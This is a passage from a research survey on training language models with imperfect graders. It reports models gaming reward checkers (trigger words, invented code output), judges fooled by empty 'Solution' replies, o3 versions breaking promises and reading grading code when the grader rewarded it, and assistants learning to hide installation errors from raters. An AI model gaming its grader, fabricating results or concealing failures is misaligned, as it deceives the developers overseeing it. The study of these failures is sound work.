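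Exploitation would produce this result, but the experiment can't confirm that it happened. Plesner and colleagues ran each judge only once and didn't identify a specific trick that the models used. They also measured each judge only on programs by the model it had trained. The small judge may therefore have been poor from the start, or the model may have shifted during training towards programs that the judge gets wrong. To tell which happened, researchers need to know exactly what errors the evaluator makes.

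### Errors that a model can learn to cause

Egashira and colleagues built their damaged arithmetic checker for that reason. They trained two open models on sums with decimals for 500 steps, then used the exact checker to test them on 500 new problems. The percentages below are shares of correct answers.

| What was wrong with the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
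| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers with a common typesetting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

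Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model still finished training well below the level it reached with an error-free checker.

Systematic false negatives also delayed learning but didn't prevent it, because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But a model couldn't avoid the false negatives if a checker rejected every answer on some topic. It would never earn a reward there, so it would learn nothing about that topic.

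When the evaluator accepted near misses, the models stopped improving long before they could do the sums exactly. Within about 50 steps the false-positive rate was close to 100%, because the models had learned to get near enough every time. With nearly every answer accepted, the training signal vanished.

The two trigger words show that exploitable errors can have different effects. In principle a model could have added either word to an otherwise sound solution, and this is roughly what happened with "Certainly". The model opened with "Certainly!", worked through the sum much as before, and usually got it right. With "python", it said it would use Python, wrote some code, and then made up the output because it couldn't run the code. For example, it gave −33.054 for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637.

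### Why the company a trigger keeps matters

The difference comes from what the model already tends to do when it uses each word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They compute how much training with the exact checker would have reinforced or discouraged each of the model's answers, then average this over the answers that contain the trigger.

Suppose two of eight answers are correct, so the exact checker's pushes are again about +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. If "Certainly" appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3, or about +0.96. If "python" appears only in wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. Rewarding "Certainly" therefore also rewards good work, at least for a while, whereas rewarding "python" rewards guessing.

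To see whether this predicts the outcome, they trained OLMo about 60 times with different three-word triggers, all of which appeared in 5–15% of its answers before training. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
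| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that went with good answers led to a plateau whether they were common or fairly rare. A common phrase that went with bad answers, "reason step by", led to collapse, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and did almost no harm. The model probably learned to add correctly before the phrase could spread, after which using it earned no extra reward.

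Exploitation therefore depends partly on whether the model learns the trick faster than the honest skill. Two variations support this. In the first, correct answers always earned the reward, but "python" earned it only some of the time. At 80%, training was slow but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the error. In the second, Egashira and colleagues started from a version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", and training with the same evaluator that had ruined the other models went much as it did with the exact checker.

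The collapse under "python" recurred over three repetitions and in a model with 32 billion parameters, so it was not due to chance or limited to small models.

### A smaller error that did more harm

One experiment in the series shows a problem with choosing evaluators by their error rates. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the correct answer and halved its range, so that it accepted errors in only one direction. The new checker accepted only wrong answers that the old one had also accepted, so its false-positive rate was lower at the start of training. The models trained with it nevertheless did worse, especially OLMo.

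Suppose the correct answer is 100. If a checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, the safest target for an uncertain model is 100, since it leaves the most room for error. Once the model's answers reliably fall within that range, the checker stops rewarding further improvement. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the safest target is 105, so this narrower range rewards the model for aiming too high.

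Using the exact checker at some training steps and the flawed one at the rest helped, but how often the exact one was needed depended on how training failed with the flawed checker alone. Where training had plateaued, using the exact checker at every tenth step reduced the plateau to a delay. Where training had collapsed, using it at every tenth step only slowed the collapse a little, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker at every second step.

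Even then, the models usually kept the trigger. They learned to include it and also solve the problem, so the flawed checker accepted everything they wrote. Steps with that checker therefore stopped changing the model, and all the useful learning came from steps with the exact checker. This was good for the model's accuracy, but a developer who used the exact checker for half the steps was getting almost nothing from the other half.

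### Test suites with holes

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens in practice when the flaws are those of a widely used evaluator rather than planted ones. Zhang trained models on 250 basic Python problems using the original tests, about three per problem, and trained identical models using about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. The original tests accept some programs that the larger set rejects. Before running the main comparison, Zhang specified it and decided how large a loss would count as important.

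After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had collected 8.37 percentage points more reward than the other models. On 292 problems outside the training set, which Zhang scored with the larger test sets, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper limit for the true difference was 0.75 points, half the loss that Zhang had decided would count as important.

The models did not learn to exploit gaps in the original tests. The share of rewarded programs that the larger tests would have rejected rose from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a change that chance could easily explain. Among programs that the original tests accepted, the untrained models in most cases already made the same mistakes at least as often. Zhang also found that only about 48% of the main model's 2,821 suspect programs were truly wrong (with an interval of 36% to 61%), and that most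 of the rest had been rejected because of defects in the larger test sets.

One reason training didn't amplify these persistent errors is that wrong programs that pass score no higher than the correct ones in the same batch. But in about 12% of the batches where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong, so training did have errors to amplify. A second reason may be that each gap in the tests is specific to one problem. A program that forgets negative numbers might pass a weak test for one function and be useless for the next, whereas "Certainly" worked everywhere. On the problem type with the most lasting errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

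The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Exploitation did not grow when training continued to 800 steps, but larger models trained for longer might find tricks that work across problems, such as detecting what the tests check. Zhang also saw signs of a small loss, 1.6 points, on the new problems whose original tests had holes. That analysis was post hoc, and the other two model families did not clearly confirm the result.

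### A judge that accepts "Solution"

AI judges can have flaws that can be exploited on almost any question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run went wrong. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given each question with a reference answer and checked whether the model's response matched it. During training, the judge kept accepting responses even after they shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) and consisted only of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

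Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such empty responses to a range of judges. These are the shares that the judges accepted on one set of questions covering many subjects:

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the better ones were already much harder to fool. Still, a judge's average performance can be a poor guide to what training will do, because training favors whichever response scores best. Before training, a model rarely answers a question with the single word "Solution", so testing the judge on ordinary answers would hardly have revealed the problem. But models often begin their answers with such words, so training could easily find the trigger. If a model's honest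 attempts at hard questions succeed less than 70% of the time, an empty response that passes 70% of the time earns more reward on average.

The flaw was fairly easy to repair once Zhao and colleagues knew about it. They cut 20,000 model answers down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost none of the ten responses, and the smaller judge agreed with human graders as well as before. However, Gupta and Joshi point out that the repaired judges have been tested only on fixed answers. A new training run could find a phrase that nobody has thought to include.

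### Models that learn to side with the grader

In all these experiments, the model had to find a trick by chance before training could reinforce it. But if training taught a model to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, the model might reason about how the grader works and exploit an error it had never triggered. Christiano worries about this kind of adversary.

This tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to measure because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that optimizes for doing the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing the model's beliefs. They train one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while the developer's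 leadership prefers double ones. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses single marks much more often than the second, the model favors the grader's preference over the leadership's.

The documents set the two authorities against each other because, in early trials that mentioned only one authority, models inferred that the others would agree with it. A change in behaviour therefore didn't show which authority the model was trying to please. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test.

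Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the developer or the users. It identified the right authority in most cases, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think this was because the model had not learned its role well.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. The results changed much less across versions when the documents set users against leadership, or either group against EU law. This counts against the explanation that later versions were just better at absorbing documents, since that should have affected all the pairs. The trend toward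 the grader was clear on some tasks and weak or mixed on others.

A further experiment tested a behavior with higher stakes than the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but then could not finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

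| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The late version's 9% would look reassuring in an ordinary honesty test, but it depended on a belief about what the grader rewards.

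This evidence comes from one training run, and the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied are not the one OpenAI released. Siding with a grader whose preferences are known also does not prove that a model can discover unknown errors. There are some signs of that ability, though. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 versions looked for or read the grading program in up to a third of attempts. Training a model to cheat also seems, in turn, to make it side with the grader more. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, and found an average shift towards the grader of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

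### What an average error rate can predict

If errors are random, the two error rates are nearly all a developer needs. They determine J, whose sign predicts whether the model will improve and whose size predicts roughly how fast. Formulas that correct for known error rates rely on the same fact. However, the rates don't distinguish errors that affect single answers from errors that affect a whole batch, and the first kind does more harm.

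When evaluators' errors are systematic, J can rank the evaluators in the wrong order. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5, and the models trained on it got 82% and 87% of sums right. A checker that accepts anything containing "python" starts with a J near 1 if the model rarely writes the word, but training on it reduced the same models' accuracy to 0.6% and 2%.

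Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of outcome to expect depends on the structure of the errors, and the amount of harm on their rate. They use this to reconcile apparently contradictory papers. Those that found noise harmless had mostly flipped verdicts at random, while one that found it destructive had used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. The evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

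A worst-case assumption therefore fits only some of these experiments. It was close to the truth for "python" and for the judge that accepted "Solution". In both cases one trick worked on nearly every question, the model already produced something like it, and the trick replaced honest work. The assumption would have been far too pessimistic for the leaky test suites, and a developer who refused to use them would have given up a usable evaluator.

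Some of this can be checked before training. Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, ran both sets of tests on them, and could predict quite well which problems would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). This check finds errors the model already makes, so it would probably miss tricks the model has yet to discover. To catch those, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the evaluator's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the training score.

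This check needn't take many trusted verdicts, because exploitation is hard to miss once it has spread. If 90% of accepted answers are wrong, the chance that a random sample of five contains fewer than two wrong ones is about 1 in 2,000. However, the model must not be able to distinguish the sample from the rest. A model that gives the answers its grader favors, and can tell when the trusted grader is judging, could pass this check too.

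## What is gained by correcting for known error rates?

When an evaluator's errors are random, a developer who knows its false-positive and false-negative rates can adjust for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two such adjustments for training with an automatic verifier. The paper uses about the simplest error model possible, in which each rate is the same for every question and answer.

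### The average verdict

Count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and let the true reward be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The average verdict is then one minus the false-negative rate on good answers, and the false-positive rate on bad ones. The gap between these averages is J, so a single equation covers both cases:

average verdict = J × true reward + false-positive rate

A verifier with a 10% false positive rate and a 30% false negative rate has J = 0.6. Its average verdict is 0.1 for bad answers and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 for good answers.

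Random errors therefore raise the floor from 0 to 0.1 and shrink the gap between good and bad from 1 to 0.6. The higher floor does no harm in training, because the training program subtracts the batch average anyway, but the smaller gap slows learning. (The same algebra can correct average scores on a test, where the floor does matter.)

### Two ways to correct

The backward correction solves the equation for the true reward:

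corrected score = (verdict − false-positive rate) / J

An accepted answer now gets (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1)/0.6, or about −0.17. These scores are wrong for every individual answer, but their averages are right:

| | Share accepted | Share rejected | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 |
| Bad answers | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 |

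The forward correction sets the push on each answer from the false-negative rate alone, without recovering the true reward. An accepted answer gets a push equal to that rate, here 0.3, and a rejected answer gets the rate minus one, or −0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 on good answers and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6 on bad answers.

The forward correction gives good answers no push on average, but it still makes them more likely, because it makes bad answers less likely and the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The average pushes on good and bad answers again differ by J, so the expected update has the same direction as with a perfect verifier and is 60% as large. A different false-positive rate would change only the size of the update, so the correction doesn't need that rate. This is useful because false positives are often harder to measure.

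### When J is small

The backward correction divides by J, so it magnifies random noise along with the signal. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1, and an accepted answer scores 6 while a rejected one scores −4. A good answer still averages 1, but it is equally likely to get either score. Measuring that average to a given precision takes about 43 times as many answers as it did when J was 0.6.

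The two forward pushes always differ by exactly 1, so they never vary this widely. But at J = 0.1, the average pushes on good and bad answers differ by only 0.1. Neither correction adds information about which answers are good.

Mistakes in the estimated rates also matter more for the backward version. If the true rates are 10% and 20%, J is 0.7. A developer who overestimates both by ten points divides by 0.5 instead, so the corrected gap between good and bad is 1.4 rather than 1. Underestimating both by ten points gives a gap of 0.78. When Cai and colleagues trained a small maths model with deliberately wrong rates, the backward correction worked well with underestimates and worse with overestimates. The forward correction's results hardly changed either way.

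### Why ordinary training cancels the correction

Replacing the verdicts with corrected scores may by itself have no effect, because the usual training loop normalizes the scores in each batch. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any rescaling. For example, in a batch with two accepted answers out of eight, raw scores of 1 and 0 become normalized scores of +1.73 and −0.58. The backward correction changes the raw scores to 1.5 and −0.17, which have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The normalized scores are then (1.5 − 0.25)/0.72 = +1.73 and (−0.17 − 0.25)/0.72 = −0.58, the same as before.

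Cai and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the batch's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they also don't subtract the batch average. As a side effect, when the verifier rejects all eight answers, the forward correction pushes every one of them down by 0.7, while the usual loop gives no push.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) base one version of their method on a variant of GRPO, the usual loop, that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They prove that in this variant the uncorrected update is, on average, exactly J times the update from a perfect verifier. So uncorrected training already moves in the right direction on average, and the correction only multiplies the size of the updates by 1/J.

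This can still matter when developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, because random errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty. Dividing the signal by J restores the balance, as does multiplying the penalty by J and taking larger steps. For random errors, the backward correction is therefore a principled way to choose a setting that developers could also tune by hand.

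Their other version keeps the division but replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. If half of the answers are good and the rates are again 10% and 30%, the corrected scores have a variance of about 0.67. Errors on good answers account for 0.29 of this and errors on bad ones for 0.125. Subtracting both leaves 0.25, the variance of error-free verdicts. With only five answers per question, the estimate is rough and can be negative, so the program replaces any value that is too low with a small positive number.

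### Where the rates come from

Rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate and treat false positives as negligible. At each training step, they send a random tenth of the rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model. They multiply the number of rejections it overturns by ten to estimate how many correct answers the first checker rejected. Dividing this estimate by the sum of itself and the number of accepted answers gives the false-negative rate for that step. They then move their running estimate of the rate a tenth of the way towards the new figure, so that it tracks changes in the model without swinging sharply between steps.

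Suppose a step produces 600 good answers and 400 bad ones, and the first checker has the usual error rates, accepting 10% of bad answers and rejecting 30% of good ones. It accepts 420 good answers and 40 bad ones, and rejects the other 540. The second checker reviews 54 of these rejections and, if it makes no mistakes, overturns about 18, which scales up to 180 of the 540. The estimated rate of rejecting good answers is then 180/(460 + 180), or 28%. This is slightly below the true 30% because the method counts the 40 accepted bad answers as good. If the second checker wrongly overturned four more rejections, the estimate would be 32%. Errors of this size are tolerable, at least for the forward correction.

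El Mansouri and colleagues estimate both rates once, before training. They set aside a fifth of the training questions, about 1,500, and alter numbers in half of the correct solutions to make wrong ones. With this sample size, their estimate of J is guaranteed to be within 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. But the guarantee applies only to solutions like those in the sample. A language model's own mistakes may look more plausible than the altered solutions, and the evaluator may accept more of them.

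### Gains when the errors are artificial

El Mansouri and colleagues first tested their correction on errors they had added themselves, so they knew the exact rates. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
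|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in all ten comparisons, and for Qwen it recovered between a fifth and just over half of the loss. The Llama results are stranger, because three corrected runs beat the run with a perfect verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. A simpler explanation is that the original settings limited Llama's performance, in which case larger updates would have helped the run with a perfect verifier too. Each figure comes from a single run.

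The main experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. In a shorter test on Llama with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, two common forms of clipping each raised the uncorrected score from 51% to about 57%, while the correction alone raised it to 58%. Combining the correction with clipping gave 60% or 61%. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, the correction still added seven or eight points on top of clipping. With very tight clipping, the correction added only about a point at the two lower noise levels and slightly lowered the score at the highest.

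Cai and colleagues also tested errors that break their own assumption. The false-positive rate was 20% throughout, but the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in ordinary formats and 45% for answers in unusual ones. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

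The gains are large, but the uncorrected run did surprisingly badly. J was at least 0.35 for every format, and models in Rad and colleagues' experiments still improved at a J of 0.3. A developer whose uncorrected training is less affected by errors has less to gain from correcting for them. The corrected runs also left out the usual division by the standard deviation, which may account for some of the gain.

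### Gains with real evaluators

The gains are smaller with real verifiers. Cai and colleagues trained four models with a rule-based checker and compared several ways of using a second opinion. Each figure is the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt across the same six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | AI judge instead | Checker, with sampled rejections overturned | The same, plus forward correction |
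|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But when models had eight attempts at each problem and needed only one success, the correction was ahead for two models and slightly behind for the other two.

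El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models as evaluators, counting a positive score as an acceptance. On their calibration sample, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of wrong solutions and rejected 39% of correct ones. For another reward model, based on Llama 3.1, the rates were 22% and 32%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.3 points with either evaluator. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 4.5 points with AceMath and 6.7 with the Llama-based evaluator. On a set of programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the correction added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

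One of their comparisons shows how uncertain these differences are. They also trained Qwen with the backward correction but divided by the ordinary, unadjusted standard deviation. By the cancellation argument, this run should have matched the uncorrected one, but with the Llama-based evaluator it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% for the uncorrected run. The paper takes the drop as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. But if the two procedures are equivalent, the 3.7-point difference comes from chance or some detail of the program, and it is larger than the 2.7 points that the full correction gained in the same test.

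### Wrong labels that match the model's mistakes

A verifier that compares answers with a key will be wrong whenever the key is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested the forward correction on errors of this kind. The key came from a published set of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to maths problems. Earlier researchers had trained on this set and concluded that models could learn almost as well from wrong labels as from right ones. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the "wrong" labels were correct, and removed them.

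Training on the remaining labels, all of them wrong, left the model 8 to 10 points behind one trained on correct labels. When half the labels were wrong, the forward correction did not consistently do better than uncorrected training, even though it was given the true error rates. It and four other modified training methods finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels.

J can be positive on average but negative on some questions. Suppose half the questions have wrong labels, and on those questions 40% of the model's wrong answers match the label. If good and bad answers are equally common on both kinds of question, the overall false-negative rate is 50% and the false-positive rate is 20%, so J, which is 1 minus both rates, is 0.3. But J is 1 on the correctly labelled questions and −0.4 on the others. On a mislabelled question, the forward correction weights a wrong answer that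 matches the label by +0.5 and the correct answer by −0.5. The backward correction gives them 2.67 and −0.67. Both corrections assume that errors are random and will average out, but a wrong label causes the same error every time.

Labels taken from the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because the model already tends to give those answers. In Zhu and Kang's runs with only wrong labels, the model's average reward was 149% higher than with correct ones, and its answers became less varied. Training reinforced the answers the model was already giving, so it did little to push the model toward better methods.

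Human labelling mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the repaired examples than on the originals. When trained on the originals with the forward correction, they still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with the repaired examples.

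### Exploitable errors

According to Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, nobody had tested either correction against an exploitable false positive. The algebra gives little reason to expect either to work. For the verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers, all because they contain the word "Certainly", and rejects 10% of correct ones, the backward correction credits 1.14 for an acceptance and −0.29 for a rejection. Wrong answers then average zero, as intended. But a wrong answer with "Certainly" always earns 1.14 and one without it always earns −0.29, so the model still gains by adding the word.

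Cai and colleagues derive the general form of this problem. If errors depend on an answer's content, the corrected update is still biased. The bias equals the covariance, among equally correct answers, between how strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer and the direction in which that answer moves the model. They suggest checking whether superficial features of an answer predict the verifier's verdict. If so, the developer should also repair the verifier or model its errors in more detail.

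The running estimate of the false-negative rate wouldn't detect this, because it is based only on rejected answers and counts every accepted answer as good. Once the model writes "Certainly" every time, there are no rejections to sample, and the estimated error rate is zero.

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts alone can solve this problem. Knowing the error rates wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose a model gives two kinds of accepted answer equally often, and one kind is right and the other wrong. Switching which kind is right would change neither the verdicts nor the error rates, but it would change which kind training should discourage.

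Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted answers to find the change to the model that would make the audited errors less likely. They then remove any part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Since they assume no false negatives, any probability the accepted errors lose must go to correct answers.

In one test, a small language model had to replace digits according to a set of rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and the wrong earlier ones, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. The audits were never wrong and there was one obvious trick to find, so results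 might be worse with many rare tricks or fallible auditors.

### Correct the rates or repair the checker?

For false negatives, the obvious alternative is to find and reward the good answers that the checker rejected. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes were words in the answer or the answer key, and differences in formatting and notation. They trained a small language model, TinyV, to review the checker's rejections. Cai and colleagues use the same model as their second checker.

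Repair can identify individual correct answers that the checker rejected, which no correction for average error rates can do. Early in one training run, the rule-based checker found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, but more careful checking lowered that to 35%. So for 15% of the questions, the model had solved the problem at least once but got no reward. Because the forward correction can't distinguish these successful attempts from the failures, it would make both less likely.

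Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points over the rule-based checker and lengthened each training step by 6%. Another system, which also sent rejections to a language model, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. A third verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on fixed answers, yet improved training by only 0.8 points. The gains from better checkers are about as large as the 1.4 to 2.4 points from the forward correction. The studies used different models and benchmarks, so we can't tell from these figures whether better checkers or the correction works better.

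Cai and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a direct comparison. Overturning sampled rejections without the correction did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, and adding the correction gained 2.0 to 3.8 points. But the second checker reviewed only about a tenth of the rejections, so most of the good answers that the first checker rejected stayed rejected. A fairer test would have the second checker review all the rejections, with and without the correction.

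The correction's main advantage over full repair is that it needs fewer second opinions. For the smaller Qwen model, it took about 8,300 calls to TinyV, and full repair would have taken roughly ten times as many. That saving is modest with a second checker as small as TinyV, but a person or a large model may be too expensive to use on every rejection and still affordable for a tenth of them.

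## Can a human evaluator's mistaken beliefs be modelled?

Human mistakes usually have causes, and a developer who knew the cause of a mistaken rating could still learn something from it. For example, a rater who approves of bad work may understand what good work is but be wrong about what the AI did. Corrections for known error rates ignore these causes and treat every mistake as random.

A simple example of a mistaken belief affecting training is the robot hand that learned to move in front of an object instead of grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that raters compared pairs of short video clips, and the robot trained on a reward model fitted to their choices. When raters chose a clip in which the hand only seemed to hold the object, the reward model rewarded what the hand was really doing, which was hovering. If it had rewarded the grasp the raters thought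 they saw, the same choice would have taught the robot to grasp.

OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Removing a false belief like this is simpler than modelling it, but it isn't always possible. Some work is too long or too technical for a rater to follow, however clearly the developer presents it.

### Raters who see only part of the work

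Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when the AI acts in a full environment but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened, and values the log at the average value of those possibilities. When comparing two logs, the rater prefers the first with probability

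1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference))

where the difference is the first log's value to the rater minus the second's, and β measures how consistently the rater chooses. Slips in choosing are therefore random errors in this model, while a false belief causes systematic ones.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, either it failed and the assistant hid the error, or the assistant never tried. The values here are invented:

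| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Success message | 6 |
| The assistant skipped it | Nothing | 0 |
| It failed openly | Error message | −5 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | Nothing | −8 |

Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure. This rater values an empty log at 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 0 = −2 and an error message at −5. With β = 1, the rater prefers the empty log 95% of the time.

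| Policy | True average value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | −1 | 2 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −2 |

Training on this rater's choices will teach the assistant to hide errors, which is the worst of the three policies. The assistant would learn to report them only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on a similar example, the behaviour switched exactly where this kind of calculation predicted.

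In deceptive inflation, the AI looks better because the rater overestimates it more. A suspicious rater can cause a different problem, called overjustification, where the AI gives up real value so that the rater won't underestimate it. For example, some installers print nothing when they succeed. If the rater takes silence to mean the assistant didn't try, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read.

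Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on a rater's partial view produces a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better. The reason is simple arithmetic:

value to the rater = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the trained policy has a lower true value but a higher value to the rater, either the overestimate must have grown or the underestimate must have shrunk. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

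Neither problem would arise if the rater knew exactly how the AI behaves and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the assistant hides every failure would read an empty log as a sign of failure. But the model holds the rater's belief fixed while training changes the AI, so a belief that was reasonable at the start can become badly wrong. Real raters may notice the change and update their beliefs, though perhaps more slowly than the AI changes.

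### When the developer knows the belief

A developer who knows what the rater believes can look for the values that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the rater's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on four simulated cases, two with the assistant that can hide errors and two with the installer that is silent when it succeeds.

| What the rater makes of an empty log | Ordinary training | Training that accounts for the belief |
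|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs and reports errors | Skips the installation (best) |
| 90% chance of a silent success | Skips the installation | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| 10% chance of a silent success | Installs with long logs | Installs with normal logging (best) |

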